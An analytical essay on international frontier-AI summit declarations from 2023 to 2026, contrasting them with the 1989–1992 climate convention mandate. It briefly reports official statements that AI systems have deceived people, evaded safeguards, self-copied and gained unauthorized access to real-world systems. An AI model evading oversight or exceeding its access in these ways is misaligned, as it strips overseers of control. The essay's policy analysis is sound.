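# Leaders' summits on frontier AI that agree on the risks but give no mandate to negotiate

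## What a summit declaration does and what a negotiating mandate adds

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies make. In 2026, heads of state and government issued several texts in which they agreed that the risks of frontier AI are serious and set out what should happen, but they told nobody to negotiate a binding agreement. Governments have been in this position before, for instance over atomic energy in 1945 and forests in 1992. The outcomes were quite different, partly because of what leaders did and left undone when they endorsed a text.

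A leaders' summit is a meeting, in person or by video, at which heads of state or government themselves agree or endorse a text. The text may be called a declaration, communiqué, call or statement. It is normally a political promise, so if a government breaks it, other governments can complain but have no legal claim. Whether a text is legally binding depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, not on its title.

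A treaty takes longer because governments must negotiate the wording, sign it and then ratify it, often with a vote in parliament, and it enters into force only once enough of them have ratified it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, restate the underlying rule that a state must consent before a legal rule binds it. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, lists the benefits of a treaty as binding obligations, a governing body and a permanent secretariat. The drawbacks it lists are the cost, the long wait for any benefit, and the risk that the talks fail or produce a treaty that does not work.

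The tobacco treaty is a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. Its parties adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which came into force in 2018. Governments tend to like this form when they can agree on a direction but not yet on numbers.

A *shared diagnosis* is a text in which governments agree what the problem is, and often what the aims should be, but not who must do what. The Paris Call of autumn 2026 is an example. A *negotiating mandate* is a formal decision assigning a named body to negotiate an agreement, usually specifying its subject, legal form, membership and deadline. The climate negotiations of 1989 to 1992 produced a clear example of each, less than two years apart.

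### From The Hague to Rio

On 11 March 1989, representatives of 24 countries signed the *Declaration of The Hague* (1989), on the protection of the earth's atmosphere. Sixteen were heads of state or government, including François Mitterrand and Helmut Kohl, and the others were ministers. The signatories declared that global warming and the loss of the ozone layer threatened the conditions of life on the planet, that most of the emissions came from industrialised countries, and that those countries had the most room to change and the most money to do it.

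Few treaties go as far as the remedy they proposed. They wanted a new or strengthened authority within the United Nations that could take effective decisions "even if, on occasion, unanimous agreement has not been achieved". The International Court of Justice would have control over those decisions. Countries that bore an abnormal burden would receive compensation, and the authority would help states get the technology they needed.

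Yet the signatories bound themselves to none of it, using only the verbs "acknowledge" and "will promote". They listed the negotiation of legal instruments among their principles and invited all states to join in developing framework conventions, but they named no body to hold the talks and set no date. Near the end they recorded that the text was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. This is among the plainest ways diplomats have to show that a text is not a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not sign.

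The mandate came in several steps through the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. The first step predated the meeting in The Hague. In resolution 43/53, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), the Assembly recognised climate change as a common concern of mankind and requested a review covering, among other things, elements for a "possible future international convention on climate".

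Pressure for a climate convention grew during 1989. The governing bodies of the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization asked their executive heads to begin preparing negotiations, a request that ministers recalled that November in the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change*. In July the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies that includes the United States and Britain, both absent from The Hague, agreed that a framework convention was urgently required. In September the Non-Aligned countries also called for a convention.

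Resolution 44/207, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1989, came close to being a negotiating mandate. The Assembly supported the preparations, urged governments to work on a framework convention "as a matter of urgency", and recommended that negotiations begin as soon as possible after an interim report from the scientific panel on climate. But it set up no committee, gave no date, and left the arrangements to its next session.

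On 21 December 1990, UN member states adopted General Assembly resolution 45/212, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990), without a vote. The title had not changed since 1988, but the operative verb had. The Assembly now "[d]ecides to establish a single intergovernmental negotiating process" for the preparation "by an Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee of an effective framework convention on climate change". The resolution also set up the other arrangements for the negotiations.

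| Part of a mandate | What it settles | Resolution 45/212 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | Who holds the talks | An Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee under the General Assembly |
| Subject | What the talks are about | Climate change |
| Legal form | Whether the result will bind | A framework convention "containing appropriate commitments", and any related instruments the states might agree |
| Participants | Who may negotiate | All members of the UN or its specialised agencies; non-governmental organisations may contribute but have no negotiating role |
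| Decisions | Consensus or voting | No rule laid down; the head of the secretariat drafts rules of procedure for the first session |
| Deadline | When the text is due | Before the UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992; first session in February 1991 |
| Secretariat | Who prepares papers and meetings | A temporary office in Geneva, under a senior official whom the Secretary-General appoints |
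| Money | Who pays | Existing UN funds, a voluntary trust fund, and a second fund so that developing countries can attend |

The entries differ in firmness. The Assembly "decides" on the committee but only "considers" that the talks "should be completed" before Rio. It describes the commitments only as "appropriate", which left the hardest question to the negotiators. Legal form can also stay open, as it did in the Durban mandate of 2011, which led to the Paris climate agreement. The gap over how decisions are made matters a great deal in practice, because under consensus a single determined government can hold up the text.

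A mandate of this kind does not oblige any state to agree to anything. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations to governments. But the Assembly can create committees, appoint staff and spend the UN's money, so it can ensure that a negotiation takes place and require someone to report on it. Here it required the committee's chairman to report to the Rio conference and the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's next session. In December 1991, when there was still no text, it urged the committee to finish in time for Rio, scheduled another session for February 1992 and allowed for one more in April.

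The committee adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, less than seventeen months after the mandate and a month before the conference. Many states had signed it by the end of the year.

The mandate probably deserves less credit for this than the dates suggest. By the time the Assembly created the committee, the G7 and the Non-Aligned countries had both asked for a convention, a working group of government representatives had met in Geneva to prepare the talks, and the Rio conference was already scheduled. The mandate could hardly have created the willingness to negotiate, but it turned that willingness into meetings with a closing date. Bringing everyone in also had an immediate drawback, because resolution 45/212 omits the majority decisions and the court's control that 24 states had proposed in The Hague.

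Developing countries wanted technology as well as rules, and this was disputed throughout the sequence. In resolution 44/207, the Assembly decided that negotiators should explore the concept of "assured access" for developing countries to environmentally sound technologies on favourable terms, and how it would fit with intellectual property rights, but it did not promise that access.

### How far leaders keep their promises

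The missing mandate would matter less if leaders reliably did what they announce at summits. For decades, researchers have measured whether they do. The longest series comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals that has published annual compliance reports since 1996. A sister group covers the G20, which includes more large economies.

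Analysts pick out a summit's commitments, which they define as specific, public, collectively agreed statements of intent to act in future, and select a sample. They then search public documents and news reports for what each member did about each commitment in the following year. Each member gets +1 on a commitment for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for action in the opposite direction. An average score S is converted to a percentage P with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1).

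In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) scored the G7's compliance at +0.61, or 80%, on 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The four previous summits had scored between 90% and 96%. In *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) found 70% compliance by the G20 on 13 of 174 commitments, with Brazil and the European Union at 92% and the United States last at 27%. Both results are close to the long-run averages, which are 78% for the G7, according to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 Évian summit, and 71% for the G20, according to the G20 Research Group.

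These numbers overstate compliance, because the formula gives 50% to a government that has started on everything and finished nothing. The sample is small, and the G20 team says it selects only commitments on which members can show some compliance within a year, which tends to leave out slow work such as negotiating a treaty. Vague wording also seems to raise scores. In the Kananaskis results, all members received full marks for "[t]aking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature" and for being determined to enhance border management. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to produce something specific, a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals. Twenty items are too few to prove that vague promises score higher, but one would expect them to.

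The method also does not separate what governments did because of the summit from what they would have done anyway, or show whether the action helped. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Commentary on the report "Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation"* makes the second point about a similar exercise, noting that a casual reader may assume that carrying out a G20 commitment is a good thing. The sample also included only two Kananaskis commitments on AI, which concerned its adoption by small firms and its use in energy systems. Both scored 88%, and neither committed governments to restrain anything.

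Economists who scored the early summits were harsher. One tally across fifteen summits gave an average score of 0.317, meaning that roughly a third of what leaders had promised came about. In *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, von Furstenberg and Daniels judged that leaders had done "not nearly as badly as cynics would have us believe" but not nearly as well as they should have.

Leaders may be able to control some of the variation in compliance. The most plausible causes of better compliance, according to *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, are more binding language and a follow-up meeting of ministers on the same subject. Both are small substitutes for a mandate. Leaders also hand work on to later summits, which the G7 Research Group calls a "remit mandate". According to the group, this can commit the next host to a subject or politely put off an issue on which the leaders failed to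 agree, and it can be hard to tell which from the wording alone.

### Soft law, hard law and results

Lawyers use the term soft law for texts that shape conduct without binding anyone. The best-known argument for soft law is that it leads to stronger cooperation later. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that states usually reach strong cooperation through intermediate steps, such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few countries. They start this way because they do not yet know how bad the problem is, what their partners can deliver or how voters at home will react. A weak first step lets each government commit only to what it is comfortable with, learn more, and go further when it is ready.

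They distinguish three routes: states can deepen an agreement's content, widen participation or harden its legal form. The climate case followed the last two. Between 1989 and 1992, participation widened from 24 states to the whole UN membership and the legal form hardened from declaration to treaty, but the content became more modest.

Even if most strong agreements began with a declaration, it does not follow that most declarations lead to strong agreements. Estimating how often they do requires also looking at the declarations that did not.

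A treaty does not guarantee results either. Steven Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, describes how, over ten years of work, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of what treaties had achieved. The resulting paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their makers intended. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective.

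Comparing this study with the Toronto scores does not show that promises work better than treaties, because the Toronto analysts ask whether a government acted on a promise, while Hoffman's team asked whether the world changed as intended, which is a much harder test. The study does weaken any case that rests on legal form alone. Hoffman's team found that where treaties had effects, they came through socialisation and shared norms more than through slow legal processes, and a declaration may have some of that influence too. On this evidence, a mandate to negotiate an AI treaty without enforcement would be worth less than its supporters might hope.

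### Who holds the technology

Enforcement depends on who controls the thing at issue, and control over frontier AI takes several forms. A state can buy the specialised chips used to train and run models, or rent computing power in a data centre abroad, but export controls (national rules that restrict the sale or remote use of a technology abroad) can block either. It can also use a finished model over the internet, on terms that the company sets and may withdraw. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Expertise moves with the people who have it. Even AI safety or security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, often depend on companies for early access. A government with none of these resources can sign a declaration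 about frontier AI, but it has little of its own to give up.

Four questions therefore serve to compare the AI texts of 2026 with the older cases:

1. **What did the leaders agree?** A diagnosis, aims or duties, and in which verbs.
2. **Whom did they tell to negotiate what, and by when?** An invitation to "continue discussions" does not count, and neither does a request for a study.
3. **What followed?** A treaty in force, a treaty that few ratified, national laws, another declaration, or nothing.
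4. **Who controlled the technology?** And had those states, or companies, agreed to the text at all?

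## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

Governments held four large international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, but none of them produced a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments came closest in Seoul, where ministers planned to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the next summit. From the first summit to the last, the number of countries endorsing the main text roughly tripled, and the text's subject moved from catastrophic risk to investment and access.

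| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Danger described | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or models that evade human oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
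| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China; not the United States or Britain | Risks to "information integrity" | A UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel, both agreed earlier |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU on a later count, including the United States, China and Britain | "Potential security aspects" | "Continued cooperation" |

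### From catastrophic risk to investment

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park and got the United States and China to endorse the same text. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and attributed the danger partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the harm hard to predict. But they resolved only to cooperate through "existing international fora" and further summits, while each country built its own risk-based policies, which might differ with national circumstances.

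Leaders met in a smaller group on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, along with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. It does not list China, which had endorsed the declaration. The listed governments also made up the leaders' session in Seoul six months later, which President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired by video. The declaration from that session is the only one of the four main texts that opens in the name of "world leaders", and it covers just ten countries and the EU.

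In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day, their ministers described specific risks from models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could deceive people, evade safeguards or copy themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

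The ministers had set a subject and a deadline, as the UN General Assembly did for climate in resolution 45/212. But they set up no committee, provided no staff or money, and did not say what legal status the thresholds would have. Nine months later, the signatories in Paris commended the two earlier summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention thresholds.

Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the Paris summit of February 2025, which is separate from the Paris Call of autumn 2026. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the priorities as wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The word "safe" remains mainly in lists of desirable qualities. The signatories launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed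 an observatory on AI's energy use. French organisers also hoped the summit would bring investment to Europe's AI industry, according to *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025).

Neither the United States nor Britain signed, and they gave almost opposite reasons. The United States objected to regulation, which it said could hold back innovation. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," Vice President JD Vance told the summit, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*. The British government complained that the text was too thin. A spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael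 Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain's stated reason looks even weaker in hindsight, because a year later the government endorsed the New Delhi text, which offers less on both global governance and national security.

India's summit produced the longest list of endorsers and the least demanding text. The Indian government announced 88 endorsements, which Malay Mail broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the later count of 89 countries and the EU. World leaders attended, but the declaration is in the name of "participants from countries and international organizations". In the full text, which NewsX (2026) printed, the endorsers "take note" of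 charters, platforms and playbooks for spreading AI more widely. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk", "safety" or "governance".

The investment pledges were more definite. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in commitments for infrastructure. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and reported that people hoping for a real shift in global governance had mixed feelings about it.

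The wording of the New Delhi declaration helps explain why the United States signed it. On the Friday of the summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The same day, the United States signed a separate declaration with India for an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India released the main declaration a day later with the United States among its signatories, Free Malaysia Today reported. In Paris the signatories had used the word "governance" five times and supported a UN dialogue on the subject. In New Delhi they created no institution and promised to respect national sovereignty, so the United States conceded nothing by signing.

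The change of subject began before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, since the leaders in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. The choice of hosts probably mattered as much as his return. Britain wanted to lead on safety testing, France wanted investment, and India, the first developing country to host, wanted to catch up with the United States and China. The longer list of participants probably also shifted attention away from safety, because most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer of their own and are more immediately concerned with affordable access than with limits on what developers may build.

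Leaders seem to have had little to do with the wording of the Paris and New Delhi texts. EU member states approved the Paris statement by written procedure on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of the New Delhi text that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February 2026, matches the final version almost word for word. Although India delayed the release by a day, it did so to collect more signatures.

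Two critics of the industry disagreed about the declaration's value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential". He thought the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all", and he wanted countries to build on them with binding law. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry had approved the agenda.

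Kak is right about the text, which contains almost nothing that a government could fail to do. Russell's point is harder to test on New Delhi alone because it depends on what people later build on a voluntary promise, but the earlier summits offer some evidence.

### The scientific report and the safety institutes

Bletchley's most direct product is a scientific report. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, would lead a "State of the Science" report collecting the evidence on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries. An interim version was out by the Seoul summit. The report became the International AI Safety Report, which has since had updates between editions. It would probably not exist in the same form if the summit had not commissioned it.

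The climate panel's interim report was the cue for negotiations to begin. Governments may find the AI report persuasive, but they have not scheduled negotiations or any other step to follow it.

The leaders in Seoul also announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of AI safety institutes. Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley, and by May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, according to the UK government. The leaders suggested the institutes could share information about models, monitor incidents and build tests together. This cooperation was optional and gave the institutes no power over companies.

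As the politics changed, so did the names of the AI safety bodies. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed this as part of a turn away from treating AI as inherently a safety problem. The network's members later dropped "safety" too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names suggest that "safety" had become an awkward word for governments to cooperate under, but they do not prove that the testing changed.

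### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The most specific promises of the whole series came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. The framework had to set out:

- thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
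- how the company would keep risks below them;
- what it would do if a model reached them.

In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But they also said their approaches "may evolve", as long as they publicly explained the changes.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, found that ten of the 16 companies had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment by the deadline of 10 February 2025. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the best grade, a B−. This test is stricter than the Toronto scoring of G7 promises, but it seems fair to hold the companies to a clear deadline that they wrote into their own promise.

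By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, making 20, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents, and the other six companies had published neither. Those six included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, had not joined the commitments.

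Some published frameworks also omit commitments the company made. METR compared 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

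The most detailed audit comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

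Nobody in Seoul agreed to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. Even so, a company could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice of each of its peers. Companies were often weak on the points that matter for the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

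The promises then began to weaken. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or softer without a clear justification. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public material, and Anthropic again ranked first, with a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

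The institute is not neutral, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That objection applies much more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of a framework. Whether the companies broke the Seoul commitments is less certain, because they had reserved the right to change their approach if they gave reasons. But their strongest promise was to stop in the extreme case, and four of the leading developers have now loosened their versions of that promise.

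### From voluntary promise to domestic law

Some of the contents of these frameworks became law in individual jurisdictions, without a treaty. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These requirements are close to what the companies had voluntarily agreed to in Seoul, except that they must now submit the framework to a regulator.

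California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework. The developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act puts comparable duties on large developers.

California's approach gives companies a reason to write vague rules, because the state can fine them for breaking their own. The audits suggest that many companies' rules are already vague. A million-dollar fine is also small for a leading developer. Still, California now requires a company to have a framework, publish it and follow it, whereas before it could quietly abandon a voluntary one.

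The summits widened participation while individual legislatures passed binding laws, two of the routes to stronger cooperation that Abbott and Snidal describe. These laws don't apply to a developer that does business in neither Europe nor the American states that have them, regardless of what its government endorsed in New Delhi.

The summits' influence is a matter of judgement, and it differs between frameworks and laws. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September, before Bletchley. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These companies would probably have adopted frameworks without the summits, although British officials did encourage developers to publish their safety policies in the run-up to Bletchley.

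The Seoul pledge more likely influenced the other companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) recorded that only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, while 13 more had promised one in Seoul. A little over a year later, 12 companies had published one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that companies announced more than half of these frameworks in 2025, the year of the Paris deadline. European law is another possible explanation, since developers could anticipate their duties under the AI Act. But companies such as Naver and G42 have less at stake in Europe than OpenAI or Google, so a public deadline and a list of signatories seem more likely to have prompted them.

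The summits had less influence on the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley, so the will to regulate came first. The Seoul commitments probably gave legislators a model to borrow, a document that most leading developers had already agreed to write and could hardly call unworkable. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

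Neither of them predicted a treaty. The summits came closest to shared international rules with the ministers' plan for common risk thresholds, but individual companies still largely set those thresholds.

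## The Call for Control and the Paris Call, autumn 2026

The word "risk", absent from the New Delhi declaration, returned to leaders' texts in autumn 2026, in two short documents seven weeks apart. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider an international institution for frontier AI. In November, some of the same governments met AI companies in Paris, where OpenAI, Anthropic and several others signed a list of promises that did not include the proposed institution. The leaders gave no mandate to negotiate on either occasion.

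### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The September call followed warnings from inside the AI industry, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. He was already in close contact with colleagues abroad. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call at the UN's headquarters in New York.

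The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Bletchley signatories had written of a potential for harm, whereas these leaders describe things that had already happened. AI systems, they write, have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". Leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outrun the ability to manage its risks. The leaders conclude that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and they make three requests:

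1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
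3. **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, though a company can test its own models and it takes a government to make testing mandatory. They asked governments for standards and reporting, without mentioning legislation.

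They also wanted oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The only access they specified, in the second request, was to expertise and testing. They did not mention chips, computing power or the models themselves.

The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers, rather than heads of state or government, signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates.

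The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the call's original signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Emmanuel Macron hosted the November meeting, and the text from that meeting praises the call, but that does not make France an original signatory. Any government could still join after the launch.

None of the 20 countries has a developer on the scale of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Netherlands probably has the most leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls exports of those machines. But the call does not commit any signatory to use such leverage.

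### Why a request to explore is not a mandate

The third request names a subject and outlines what the institution would do. It lacks nearly everything else that the UN General Assembly settled for the climate talks in resolution 45/212: a negotiating body, a legal form, a deadline, a secretariat and money. Hindustan Times adds that the leaders created no agency, technical thresholds or global testing regime, and that governments would still have to negotiate these.

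The twenty signatories also had no power to give such an instruction, since they make up about a tenth of the UN's membership and can't give orders to the rest. They could have announced that they would propose a General Assembly resolution setting up a committee, but they didn't. A government could satisfy a request to "explore" by holding a seminar. The Assembly's first climate resolution, in 1988, at least commissioned a review.

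The two initiators described their proposal more boldly than the text does. Stubb says in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish, that the signatories are encouraging UN members to act so that the world has international bodies with these powers. This goes well beyond the text's request to explore whether to create one. Støre says in the same release that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control, but none of the text's three requests concerns pace.

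Støre also compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites and is based on a treaty that governments first had to negotiate. The comparison illustrates the goal but also shows how many steps the leaders left out.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the initiative the same day and urged member states to carry out the third request, using almost the same words. He also welcomed a brief on safety and the loss of human control from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Neither he nor the signatories tied any next step to the panel's work.

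Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of a technology. A global agreement, he says, would take years, during which the companies could carry on undisturbed. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

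His criticism applies especially well to one signatory, Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office already oversees the largest models under the AI Act. The criticism is weaker as an argument against negotiating, because governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate, and the climate talks moved quickly once they had a mandate. His remedy also depends heavily on the United States, which signed neither autumn text.

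### From Évian to the Élysée

Macron's meeting on 9 November grew out of the G7 summit at Évian, which France also hosted. Political leaders and heads of AI companies held talks there on 17 June, and the French presidency presented the November meeting as a continuation, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The Paris signatories list the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts they are building on, along with the Seoul commitments, a Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control. Évian's main contribution seems to have been the format of leaders and executives talking together.

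About 50 people took part, in person at the Élysée Palace or by video. ABC Color lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with the US Treasury secretary and officials from the UN and the OECD. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI and the researcher Yoshua Bengio also took part.

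"Le constat est partagé," Macron wrote afterwards. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) translates this as "There is a shared understanding of the situation." A *constat* is a record of established facts. It is also the French name for the form two drivers sign after a collision to record what happened, leaving their insurers to work out who pays. The word suits the Paris text, which records agreement on the risks but gives no mandate to negotiate.

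Macron went on to say that he had obtained commitments "de tous", from everyone. That is hard to square with the list of signatories.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Published lists of the states differ. On the day of the meeting, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and the Canadian technology site BetaKit also gave six. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, already included Japan. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

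Nine is almost certainly the better figure. The Dutch government's list is later than the Canadian government's, which was still "being updated" according to its page, and all three additional countries had taken part in the meeting. Stanciuc's article appeared after the Dutch page but probably relied on the Canadian list.

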